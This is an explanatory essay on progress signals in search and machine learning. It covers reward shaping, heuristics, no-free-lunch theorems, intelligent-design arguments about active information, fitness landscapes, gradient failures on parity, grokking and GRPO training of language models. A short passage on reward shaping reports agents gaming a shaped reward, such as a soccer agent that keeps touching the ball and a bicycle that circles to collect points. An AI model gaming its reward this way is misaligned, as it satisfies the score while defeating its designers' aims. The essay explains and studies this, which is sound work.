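The program is so fast because it already contains the line. It compares each copy with the stored line and counts the matching characters to find the closest copy. Someone who saw only these counts could work out the whole line one character at a time, just as one could open Simon's defective safe one dial at a time. Starting from any string, they would change the first character until the count rose, or restore it if the count fell, and then do the same for each of the other 27. This takes at most 26 tries per character, or 728 in all.

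A program that only reported whether a whole string was right would have to store the same line as one that counts correct characters. The programs differ in how much each answer reveals about that line. A "no" rules out one of 10⁴⁰ possible strings, whereas a count from 0 to 28 gives up to log₂29 bits, or about 4.9.

Dawkins called his weasel program "misleading in important ways", because natural selection doesn't compare organisms with a distant target. It depends on whether they survive and reproduce. The program therefore doesn't show whether a progress signal can work when nobody has stored the answer.

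### Rewards for getting closer

People who train reinforcement learning agents often have to invent a progress signal. An agent rewarded only at the goal may wander for a long time before it gets any reward, so designers add smaller rewards for getting closer. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer-playing agent with an extra reward for touching the ball, which might learn to keep touching it instead of trying to win. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described rewarding a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal without punishing it for driving away. It drove in circles around its starting point.

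Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a numerical version of the bicycle example. The bicycle loses 1 point for every step, and the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. If it moves one place forward and one place back, it gains 2 points and then loses 1, so it can collect points forever without reaching the goal. The designer can fix this by subtracting another 3 points for each step back. A round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

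The slides explain a paper by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, that generalises this remedy. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which works like height on a hill. When the agent takes action a and moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 now if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

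These extra rewards never change which policy is best. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of everything the designer has added is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀). (If the task ends at a goal, the designer must set the potential there to zero, or the last term will remain too.) Since −Φ(s₀) depends only on the agent's starting state, every policy's total shifts by the same amount, and whichever policy was best before is still best.

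Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward can offer this guarantee without further assumptions about the environment.

### Perfect estimates

The guarantee holds for any potential, including a useless one. A potential of zero everywhere, for example, adds nothing. The most helpful choice is the optimal value function V*, the value of each state to an agent that acts as well as possible from then on. For the best action in any state,

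V*(s) = r + γV*(s′),

where r is the ordinary reward for that step. (If the step can turn out in several ways, the right-hand side is an average over them.) For any worse action the right-hand side is smaller. If the designer uses V* as the potential, the agent receives r + γV*(s′) − V*(s) at each step, which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. An agent that cares only about its next reward will then choose the best action every time.

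For example, suppose an agent in a corridor gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the far end, and γ is 0.9. V* is 1 when the agent is one step from the end, 0.9 at two steps, 0.81 at three and 0.729 at four. From three steps away, a step towards the end gives 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, while a step back gives 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81, or about −0.15. The last step also gives zero, because the reward of 1 cancels the potential of 1 that the agent gives up. The agent therefore gets zero for every step towards the goal and an immediate penalty for every step away from it.

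An agent moving at random from the closed end of a 100-step corridor takes about 10,000 steps on average to find the reward. If it can use the potential to compare the two directions at each point, it can walk straight there.

But someone had to fill in V* for every cell first. Anyone who has those numbers and knows where each action leads can read off the best route, so the designer has given the agent the solution in another form. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* supports this by proving that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout as one that gets no extra rewards but starts with the potential built into its estimates. If the potential is V*, the second learner starts with every action in a state rated at the value of the best one, so it only has to learn which actions are worse. Designers can usually only approximate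 such values, whether with process rewards, which score the steps of a language model's reasoning, or with clade metaproductivity, the expected performance of the best agent in a self-modifying agent's lineage.

The same thing happens in route-finding with A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. For each place n it has reached, A* adds the distance travelled so far, g(n), to an estimate of the distance remaining, h(n), and it explores next from the place with the lowest sum. If h is exact, every place on a shortest route has a sum equal to the length of that route, and every other place has a higher sum. Suppose the shortest route passes through 20 junctions with three onward roads at each. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways to make those 20 choices. With an exact h, and with ties going to the place nearer the goal, A* explores only the 20 junctions on a shortest route.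 With h set to zero, it explores every place that is nearer to the start than the goal is.

Computing an exact h can take as much work as searching without it. *Beyond Single-Step Updates* (Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg, 2025) describes methods that learn h by reinforcement learning. These methods typically revise a state's estimate by taking its best neighbour's estimate and adding the distance to that neighbour, so information about distance spreads gradually from the goal. Hadar and colleagues instead search several steps ahead before each revision. In either case, the computer does much of the solving while it learns h.

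### Estimates from people who don't know the solution

Route planners often use the straight-line distance to the destination as h. This is the distance a driver would cover if no buildings, rivers or one-way streets were in the way. The planner can calculate it from two sets of coordinates without knowing any route. It is usually less than the driving distance, but it is smaller for places closer to the destination, which is enough to make the search favour roads that lead roughly the right way. Because the straight line is never longer than the real route, A* still finds the shortest route.

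Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, note that people who work on automated planning typically get their estimates by solving an easier version of the problem. In a sliding-tile puzzle, for example, one can count the moves each tile would need if tiles could pass through one another, and a person can write that rule without ever having solved such a puzzle.

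Ng and colleagues tried something similar on a square grid where the agent starts in one corner and must reach the opposite one. Each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends the agent in a random direction. Klassen explains that they expected each attempt to make about 0.8 steps of progress, so they estimated the number of attempts needed by dividing the number of steps to the goal by 0.8. The potential is the negative of this estimate, so a cell 18 steps from the goal gets −18/0.8, or −22.5. The estimate ignores the effect of failed moves that send the agent sideways or backwards, but using it doesn't require working out the exact values.

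A useful estimate can come even from an agent with no skill. Cheng and colleagues built a row of ten cells in which moving left soon brings a small reward, while moving right brings a penalty first but more reward in the long run. They took one set of value estimates from a short-sighted agent and another from an agent that moved at random. The random agent collected less reward from the starting cell, but its estimates were the better guide because they rose and fell across the row much as V* does. A learner using them could find the best policy while giving much less weight to distant rewards, which it could not do at the same weighting with the short-sighted agent's estimates.

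An estimate therefore mainly needs to rank states in roughly the right order. In the corridor, a potential that fell by one with each step away from the end would also send a greedy agent the right way.

Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) showed in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* that if a value estimate is off by ε, an agent that looks only one step ahead can do worse than the best policy by an amount on the order of γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 this is 9ε, because many small mistakes add up. If the agent plans k steps ahead, the loss is at most on the order of γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ), which is about half of ε when k = 10. So the less accurate the estimate, the further ahead the agent has to plan to keep the loss small.

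### No free lunch

Straight-line distance works as a progress measure because roads mostly continue in roughly the direction they start. David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorem for search rules out a method that works without any such regularity.

For example, suppose four closed boxes each contain a card marked 0 or 1, and all 16 arrangements are equally likely. If a searcher opens two boxes and finds a 1 in both, four arrangements remain, and each unopened box contains a 1 in two of them. So the cards already seen give no information about the others, and no order of opening the boxes is better than any other.

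The theorem extends this to any finite set of candidates and any finite set of scores, where a "problem" is one way of assigning scores to all the candidates. It covers search methods that never try the same candidate twice and are judged only by the scores they have found after a given number of tries. For any level of performance, any two such methods reach exactly that level on the same number of possible problems. If every problem is equally likely, all these methods do equally well on average. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares a method that always looks for lower scores with one that always looks for higher ones. Even when the aim is to find a low score, the second method beats the first by as much as it loses to it, summed over all possible problems.

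This is less alarming than it sounds, because almost all of these assignments are random jumbles in which similar candidates have unrelated scores. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, describes a sharper version of the theorem that identifies the collections of equally likely problems to which it applies. Such a collection must be closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the scores among the candidates in any of its problems always produces a problem that is also in the collection.

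Silent safes meet this requirement. In each safe, one combination scores 1 and the rest score 0, so shuffling the scores only moves the 1 to a different combination. So if every combination is equally likely to be the right one, no burglar can do better than trying them one after another.

The weasel scores don't meet this condition. There are about 10⁴⁰ possible target lines, and each gives the strings a different set of scores. Shuffling the scores for one line could give a string with 27 matches a score of 3, and the shuffled scores would no longer be counts of matches with any line. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this collection, and the letter-by-letter method works for every target line. Using that method requires knowing that the score counts matches, but not knowing the target line.

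Igel and Toussaint argue that most real problems belong to collections that aren't closed under permutation. A collection isn't closed if neighbouring candidates never differ in score by the largest possible amount, or if no problem in it has as many local optima as it could. Closed collections are also very rare. With four boxes and two possible cards, only 31 of the 65,535 possible collections of arrangements are closed.

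Wolpert warns that we can't choose a search method just from knowing that some problems occur more often than others. A method does well to the extent that it fits the problems people give it, so someone who recommends hill-climbing still needs a reason to think its assumptions fit those problems. That reason is knowledge about a class of problems, which a person can have without knowing the solution to any of them.

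### Active information

William Dembski and Robert Marks drew a stronger conclusion. Dembski is a leading defender of intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than natural selection does. In Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, they proposed a way of measuring how much help a search has received. If a blind search succeeds with probability p and the actual search with probability q, the difficulty of the problem is −log₂p bits, the difficulty that remains is −log₂q bits, and the difference,

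log₂(q/p),

is the active information.

Their example is a lock with five wheels numbered from 0 to 9. Eight blind tries have an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening it, a difficulty of 13.6 bits. Knowing that every digit is even leaves only 3,125 combinations, which lowers the difficulty to 8.6 bits. The hint provides 5 bits, one for each halving of the possibilities from 100,000 to 3,125.

Dembski and Marks argue that this information comes from the programmer, who builds knowledge of the problem into the search. They have a point about the weasel program. A search that is practically certain to find the line has about 133 bits of active information, and Dawkins supplied them when he typed the line in. In *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature*, Dembski (2009) cited the paper's critique of that program as a reason to read the paper as support for intelligent design.

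If a search succeeds because it has help, we still have to explain where the help came from. In *The Search for a Search* (2010), Dembski and Marks treat the choice of a good search as a search in its own right and try to measure how difficult that search is. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) gives a related theorem that at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of all possible search strategies gain b bits or more over blind search. For a gain of 20 bits, this is at most about one strategy in a million, so a strategy picked at random is very unlikely to be that good.

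Critics reply that nobody picked at random. Häggström's *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005) examined the assumptions behind Dembski's earlier use of the no-free-lunch theorems and concluded that the argument was irrelevant to evolutionary biology. Dembski and Marks defend the uniform distribution with Bernoulli's principle that people with no prior knowledge should treat all possibilities as equally likely. Häggström answered, in an exchange covered by *Häggström* (Panda's Thumb, 2007), that the uniform distribution is a model assumption. Ignorance about the world may be a reason to start with equal odds, but it isn't evidence that the world is randomly arranged.

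The biologist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English made the objection more concrete in *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015). They imagine an organism with a DNA sequence of 1,000 bases. Each sequence has 3,000 neighbours that differ from it in one base. In each generation the organism changes to its fittest neighbour if that neighbour is fitter than its current sequence. After one move, it is about 3,001 times as likely to have the fittest possible sequence as it would be after one random draw. By Dembski and Marks's measure this is about 11.6 bits of active information, although nobody gave the organism any information about the target.

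I don't think this part of the reply is very strong. Drawing 3,001 sequences at random and keeping the fittest would do equally well, and Dembski and Marks already count repeated tries as a source of active information.

The stronger part of the argument is that fitness is smooth, meaning that similar sequences tend to have similar fitness. If fitness had no pattern, changing one base would be as disruptive as changing all 1,000. Felsenstein and English argue that in real organisms the ordinary laws of physics keep most interactions weak, so two harmful changes are usually worse than either alone. In the most favourable case, where the organism never gets stuck on a local optimum, it can reach the fittest sequence from about 10¹⁰⁷ starting points in at most 49 moves, examining at most 147,000 neighbouring sequences. A blind search of that many sequences would succeed only if one of them happened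 to be the fittest.

Felsenstein and English leave the question of why the laws of physics are like this to cosmologists. The answer makes no difference to a search, because smoothness helps an organism reach fitter sequences even though nobody knew in advance which those were. Dembski and Marks say that knowing something about either the combination of a locked safe or how its lock works improves one's chances of opening it. They measure both kinds of knowledge in bits, but only knowledge about the combination is knowledge of the answer.

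A perfect progress signal amounts to a solution, but a useful one doesn't have to. A perfect signal for chess would give the true outcome of every position, and anyone who had it could play perfectly by looking one move ahead, so producing it would mean solving chess. The usual piece count (nine points for a queen, five for a rook, and so on) takes only a few lines to write down. It misleads a player who could win by giving up the queen, but a player who looks far enough ahead to see the checkmate will find the sacrifice anyway, without knowing beforehand which positions the count gets wrong.

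## Local optima, plateaus and misleading gradients

Hill-climbing depends on small changes to a candidate producing small, informative changes in its score. Its great virtue, Minsky wrote in 1961, is that the work of finding the best direction grows only in proportion to the number of adjustable settings. Going from 100 settings to 200 roughly doubles the number of small changes to test, but it makes the number of possible combinations astronomically larger.

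The searcher also has to know which candidates are similar, and Minsky called whatever ties them together a "heuristic connection". Even with one, the searcher may stop at a false peak. Minsky thought that on really difficult problems it is usually harder to find any significant peak at all, although many people took false peaks to be the main obstacle. On such problems a small change tends to make either no difference or a very large one, so most of the space is flat. He called this the "Mesa Phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills. Small steps on flat ground amount to aimless wandering, and a searcher who takes steps large enough to leave it is hardly hill-climbing any more.

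### Three scores with the same best string

Computer scientists have since worked out how much false peaks and flat regions slow a very simple program, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (Lehre and Oliveto, 2017) describes how it works. The program starts with a random string of n bits. At each step it copies the string, flipping each bit with probability 1/n, and replaces the string with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. On average one bit flips. About 37% of copies have no flipped bits, another 37% have one and 18% have two, but any number up to n is possible.

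Consider three scores that are all highest for the string of n ones. OneMax counts the ones. Needle gives 1 to the all-ones string and 0 to every other string. Trap counts the zeros, except that it gives n + 1 to the all-ones string. For n = 100, they compare as follows:

| Score | No ones | 50 ones | 99 ones | 100 ones | Average steps to the best string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | 0 | 50 | 99 | 100 | about 1,250 |
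| Needle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | about 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Trap | 100 | 50 | 1 | 101 | about 10²⁰⁰ |

As with Simon's two safes, only the progress signal differs. (The program would take just as long if the best string were any other string and the scores counted matches with it.)

On OneMax, if i bits are still wrong, the next copy has a probability of at least i/(en) of correcting one of them and changing nothing else, where e is about 2.718. For n = 100, an improvement therefore takes at most about five steps on average when 50 bits are wrong, and about 270 when one is. *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* (2011) uses this bound to prove that the average total number of steps is at most en(1 + ln(n/2)), or about 1,335 for n = 100. For large n the true average is close to en ln n, which gives the 1,250 in the table.

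On Needle, the program accepts every copy, so it wanders at random until it finds the best string. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Doerr, 2020) cites a proof that this takes about 1.58 × 2ⁿ steps. At a billion steps a second, that is about 60 trillion years for n = 100. Guessing whole strings at random would take only 2ⁿ tries on average. The program is slower because 37% of its copies are identical to the original. A language model that fails every attempt at a training problem is in much the same position, because it never receives a reward.

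On Trap, the score improves whenever the program turns a one into a zero, so the program soon reaches the string of all zeros. Only the all-ones string scores higher, and to reach it the program must flip all 100 bits in a single copy, which has a probability of 1 in 100¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Random guessing needs about 10³⁰ tries, so following this score makes the search about 10¹⁷⁰ times slower than ignoring it. No score can be worse for this program, up to a constant factor, because for strings of n bits every step has at least a 1 in nⁿ chance of producing the best string.

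Trap nevertheless gives as much information about the best string as OneMax does, and it misleads only a searcher who assumes that a higher score means a string closer to the best one. A searcher who knew how Trap worked would look for low scores, arrive at a string with 99 ones and flip the last zero.

Milder versions of these obstacles can still take many steps to overcome. Suppose a score correctly counts the ones in a string of n bits until only m zeros remain, then drops to zero until every bit is a one. The program has to flip those m bits in the same step, and Lehre and Oliveto show that this takes between nᵐ and e × nᵐ steps on average. With n = 100, the average is at least 10,000 steps for m = 2 and at least ten billion for m = 5.

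A plateau takes less time to cross if the score gives credit for intermediate steps. The Royal Road functions divide the string into blocks of d bits and give credit for each block that consists entirely of ones. According to *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023), the program's running time on them is proportional to 2ᵈ × (n/d) × log(n/d + 1). For 20 blocks of five bits, this expression is about 2,000. With a single block of 100 bits, the function is the same as Needle. The designer of such a score has to know which bits belong together.

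### Remedies and their assumptions

The simplest remedy for a false peak is to start again from another random string. This is practical only if a fair share of starting points lead to the top. If one start in 20 does, the searcher needs 20 attempts on average. On Trap with 100 bits, a climber that always flips the single bit that helps most reaches the top only if it starts at the best string or one of its 100 neighbours, so it would need about 10²⁸ restarts.

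Another remedy is to make larger jumps. Doerr describes a variant of the (1+1) program that picks its mutation rate at random, so it fairly often flips many bits at once. For any score, its running time is at most on the order of nᵝ × 2ⁿ, where β is a setting greater than 1. On Trap, with β = 1.5 and n = 100, this is about 10³³ instead of 10²⁰⁰, which is still not quite as good as random guessing. Larger jumps are practical when a better candidate is a few bits away.

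The Metropolis algorithm sometimes accepts a worse candidate. It accepts a change that lowers the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1, it accepts a loss of one point 37% of the time and a loss of five points 0.7% of the time. Simulated annealing usually lowers the temperature during the search. Both methods work best when the valleys between peaks are shallow. On Trap, a searcher leaving the all-zeros string one bit at a time loses 99 points before reaching the last step.

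A searcher can also keep a population of candidates and combine them. The biologist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a population climbing a fitness landscape. *How to Break Through the Ceiling of Scientific Progress?* recounts his argument that natural selection alone would hold the population at a local peak. In a small population, random fluctuations in which genes survive can carry it off the peak, and recombination can produce combinations of genes far from the existing ones.

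Recombination helps if different candidates have different parts of the answer right. Suppose a 100-bit string consists of 20 five-bit blocks, each with its own small Trap score. *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) gives a bound on the (1+1) program's time that is on the order of 3 × 10¹⁰ steps here, because the program has to flip a whole block at once. If every block is already all ones in some member of a population, a method that copies whole blocks can assemble the best string without any such flip. But the population has to stay varied, and the method has to know or discover where the blocks are.

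A searcher who knows the blocks doesn't need a population. Trying all 32 settings of each block in turn, and keeping the best, takes 640 trials. This is hill-climbing in which each step changes a whole block. Minsky had suggested that a different heuristic connection might make hill-climbing feasible again. When nobody knows a suitable connection, some methods, such as novelty search, stop following the score and look for candidates unlike those they have already seen.

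### Peaks that take too long to reach

These remedies all deal with a search that stops too early. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) distinguishes this from a less familiar failure, in which the search takes exponentially long to reach any peak. This can happen even when there is only one peak.

Suppose the eight strings of three bits have the following order, from the lowest score to the highest:

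000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100.

Each string differs from the next by one bit, so a climber starting at 000 can visit all eight, ending at the peak, 100, which is only one flip from the start. With 100 bits, the same pattern allows a climb of 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 steps. There are no false peaks, and every step raises the score, so the climber eventually reaches the top.

Victor Klee and George Minty devised a well-known example of an exponentially long climb. A climber can avoid it by always taking the steepest step, which in the three-bit case leads straight from 000 to 100. But researchers have built other landscapes on which even the steepest climb is that long, and some on which every uphill path from a particular starting point is exponentially long.

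These landscapes don't have to be very complicated. If each bit has a best setting that doesn't depend on the others, as in OneMax, no climb by single flips takes more than n steps. If the bits interact in pairs and these pairs form a tree, no climb takes more than n(n + 1)/2 steps, which is 5,050 for n = 100. Kaznatcheev and Volgering construct a somewhat more complex landscape on which all climbs from one starting point are exponentially long. Its bits fit into a row of overlapping groups of at most four bits, so that bits that interact always share a group. A program that is given the formula for the score can use this arrangement to find the highest peak quickly, but a climber that only compares the scores of neighbouring strings cannot.

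A cleverer method might find a peak on any landscape without climbing step by step. To study this question, David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis defined a class of problems called PLS, for polynomial local search. The task in each problem is to find any local peak, not necessarily the highest. A computer can quickly score any candidate, and can quickly find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. A problem in the class is PLS-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. A quick method for one PLS-complete problem would therefore solve every problem in PLS quickly, just as a quick method for satisfiability would for every problem in NP.

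Finding a local peak is PLS-complete even when the score depends only on single bits and pairs of bits. Most researchers believe that some problems in PLS have no quick method. If they are right, no program, whether or not it works by climbing, can quickly find a local peak on every such landscape. Yet every such landscape has a local peak, and anyone who reaches one can recognise it by checking its neighbours.

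Biologists commonly assume that evolution on a fixed landscape soon reaches a local peak, but this does not hold on every landscape. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) examines the NK model, in which each of N genes contributes to fitness in a way that depends on K others. It shows that finding a local peak is PLS-complete for K of 2 or more. It also shows that some of these landscapes have starting points from which every path of beneficial single mutations is exponentially long, a result that doesn't rely on any unproved belief about PLS.

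Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, called landscapes "easy" if populations can reach a local peak in a moderate number of steps, and hard if they cannot feasibly reach any peak. On a hard landscape, a population could keep adapting without ever reaching a peak, even though the landscape is finite and never changes. These are worst-case results, and Kaznatcheev left how common hard landscapes are in nature as an empirical question. Hard landscapes may be uncommon if Felsenstein and English are right that most interactions within organisms are weak.

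### Local minima in neural networks

Training a neural network works like hill-climbing, except that it tries to minimize a number, called the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The outputs depend on the network's weights, and the gradient shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent changes all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a random batch of examples at each step. The equivalent of a false peak is a spurious local minimum, where every small change to the weights raises the loss even though better weights exist elsewhere.

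How often training gets stuck in a local minimum depends partly on the size of the network. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026), a network with a single layer of hidden neurons learns to imitate another such network. If both have the same number of hidden neurons, many training runs end at one of a few distinct levels of loss above zero. In an experiment where the imitated network had 17 hidden neurons, giving the learner one extra neuron left these bad minima in place, but giving it two extra neurons strongly suppressed them.

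Adding neurons doesn't always remove the bad minima. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) describes a fixed target of three neurons, pointing at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees, for which a spurious minimum exists no matter how many neurons beyond three the learner has. The paper's remedy is to add skip connections, which carry a network's input past a layer. The proof doesn't show how often training ends up in the bad minimum, so it is compatible with the other result. Together they suggest that local minima are more of a problem for networks barely large enough for their task than for larger ones, though both results concern small networks with artificial targets.

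### Gradients that barely depend on the answer

A network can also fail to learn when local minima don't seem to be the cause. In a parity problem, somebody secretly picks a subset of the d positions in a bit string. Each string's label is "odd" or "even", depending on the number of ones in those positions, and the learner has to predict the labels from examples. If the secret positions are 1 and 3, the label is "even" for 101 and "odd" for 100.

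Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all strings. For example, the parity of bit 1 and the parity of bits 1 and 2 agree on 00 and 10 but disagree on 01 and 11. A guess at the subset that is wrong about one bit out of 30 therefore predicts no better than a coin toss, just like a guess that is wrong about all 30. If accuracy is the score, the 2ᵈ possible subsets form a Needle landscape.

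Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network that was large enough to represent every parity function. It learned less well as d grew, and at around d = 30 it did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training. To explain this, they asked how much the gradient at any given weights would change if the secret subset were a different one. They proved that its variance across all the possible subsets is at most

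G²/2ᵈ,

where G measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. For d = 30, the typical difference due to the secret subset is at most about 1/33,000 of G, and for d = 100 it is less than 10⁻¹⁵ of G.

The reason is easiest to see when the loss is the squared error. The gradient then depends on the secret subset only through the correlations between the labels and certain functions that the network determines. Different parity functions are uncorrelated, so the squares of any one function's correlations with all 2ᵈ parities add up to at most the function's average square. On average, then, each squared correlation is at most 1/2ᵈ times the function's average square. This bound holds for every architecture, however wide or deep the network is.

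Each example gives an equation about which bits are in the subset. If no labels are wrong, a computer can find the subset by solving these equations with the ordinary method for simultaneous equations. A little over 100 random examples are usually enough for d = 100. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that even SGD can learn parities in a feasible time, given small batches and carefully designed starting weights that don't depend on the secret subset. The difficulty therefore comes from relying on a gradient averaged over many examples, because averaging loses almost all the information in the individual examples.

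Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested the effect of supplying intermediate answers. Each input was a set of k small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the final label gave only the parity of the slopes. They trained one network on this label alone and another on the slope of each line as well. For larger k, the network without slope labels made no progress in 20,000 steps, while the other learned the task within 2,500. Whoever supplies the slope labels must already know that the answer depends on the slopes, but need not know how to recognise a slope in an image.

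### Progress behind a flat loss

The same theorem allows a much more informative gradient when the secret subset is small. If the subset contains three bits out of 50, there are 19,600 possibilities instead of 2⁵⁰. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that many kinds of network can learn such problems. They tested strings of up to 30 bits with secret subsets of up to four bits, and the number of training steps grew roughly as a power of the string's length. In most cases the loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly.

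Barak and colleagues found evidence that this is not a random search that eventually gets lucky. Someone guessing subsets at random is more likely to succeed on the first try than on any particular later one, but none of their million training runs succeeded near the start. The time a run took also depended mainly on its starting weights and much less on which random examples it received.

They explain the delay by a small difference in the gradient that builds up over many steps. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the label is the product of the k secret bits. The gradient for the weight on an input depends on the average of the label times that input, over the strings that activate the neuron. If the input is one of the secret bits, it appears twice in this product and cancels out (since 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1), leaving a product of k − 1 bits. Otherwise the product has k + 1 bits.

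For a neuron that is active when most of its inputs are +1, these two products can have different averages. With five inputs and a secret pair, the gradient has size 3/16 for each secret input and 1/16 for each of the other three. Training amplifies this difference long before the predictions improve. To measure progress, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which grew steadily while the loss was flat. Anyone can compute this measure without knowing the secret bits, but showing that it was worth tracking took a theory of how the network learns. On longer strings the number of steps grew faster than the power law predicted, so gradual amplification doesn't make large instances easy.

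Researchers have found similar hidden progress in networks that learn modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. With 31 numbers on the clock, 20 + 15 is 4. A network may get all its training examples right early on but fail on pairs it hasn't seen until much later, when its accuracy on them rises sharply. This delayed improvement is called grokking. Part of the suddenness can come from measuring progress by accuracy, which stays at zero for each pair until the network scores the right answer above every other. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a measure with a threshold can jump even when the underlying quantity changes smoothly.

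In the best-known analysis of grokking, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a trained network did modular addition, then tracked how that method had formed during the plateau. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive progress measures for a network's internals this way, by analysing the finished mechanism and then applying the measure to earlier stages of training. Such a measure can explain a success afterwards, but nobody could have used it to guide the first search.

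Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, compare a measure of this kind with one that requires less knowledge. Both measures use a network's hidden features, the values it computes just before its output layer. The first, the Fourier fraction, is the share of the variation in these features that depends only on the sum a + b, so computing it requires knowing that the answer depends on that sum. For the second, they keep the features fixed, fit a new output layer to the training examples and test it on pairs the network hasn't trained on. This requires labels for those pairs, but no theory of modular addition.

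They trained 20 networks on addition with 31 numbers and examined updates 4,500 to 12,000, a range they had chosen beforehand. Over this range the training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90% and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. In every run the refit output layer reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did, so the features were good enough for that accuracy long before the network's own output layer achieved it.

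The loss can stay level because it depends on the network's confidence as well as on whether it is right. In a small transformer (the type of network behind language models), the training loss even rose while accuracy on unseen pairs approached 100%. Someone who stopped training when the loss stopped falling would have missed the improvement. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used an update rule that, apart from gradually shrinking the weights, takes steps of the same length however small the gradient is. Their networks may therefore keep moving on a plateau where others would slow down.

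Some recent work looks for partial progress on a wider range of tasks. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that during the plateau, transformers often learn the easier parts of a task, such as the final carry in a long addition, while still failing on the rest. They also tend to produce repetitive outputs. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits the loss into components, groups the examples whose components change in similar ways, and looks for moments when a group's improvement suddenly speeds up although the total loss is flat. This can reveal that a model has begun to learn something before anyone knows what it is.

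## Training language models on problems they never solve

A network that learns modular addition gets feedback on every example, so its weights can keep improving while the loss is flat. But a language model that learns from pass/fail rewards gets no feedback from a problem it never solves. The reward leaves its weights unchanged, so the model can get stuck on a plateau.

In this kind of training, a program checks the model's answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The standard algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which handles each problem in four steps:

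1. The model produces a group of N rollouts, or complete attempts at the problem.
2. The checker gives each rollout a reward Rᵢ of 0 or 1.
3. The algorithm calculates an advantage for each rollout, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄)/(s + ε). Here R̄ is the group's mean reward, s is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. The algorithm changes the weights to make rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

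Suppose one of 16 rollouts succeeds. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the success has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure has an advantage of about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0/ε = 0.

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, spell out what this does to the update. If we leave aside a limit on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting away from the original model, the update is proportional to

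Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇log π(oᵢ),

where ∇log π(oᵢ) is the change in the weights that would make rollout oᵢ more likely. When every Aᵢ is zero, so is the whole sum. (This also happens when every rollout succeeds, but then the model has little left to learn from the problem.)

If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of N rollouts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.001 and N = 16, this is about 1.6%, so the model learns nothing from more than 98% of groups. Groups of 64 would raise the figure to about 6% but would require four times as many rollouts. If p is one in a million, only about one group of 16 in 62,500 contains a success.

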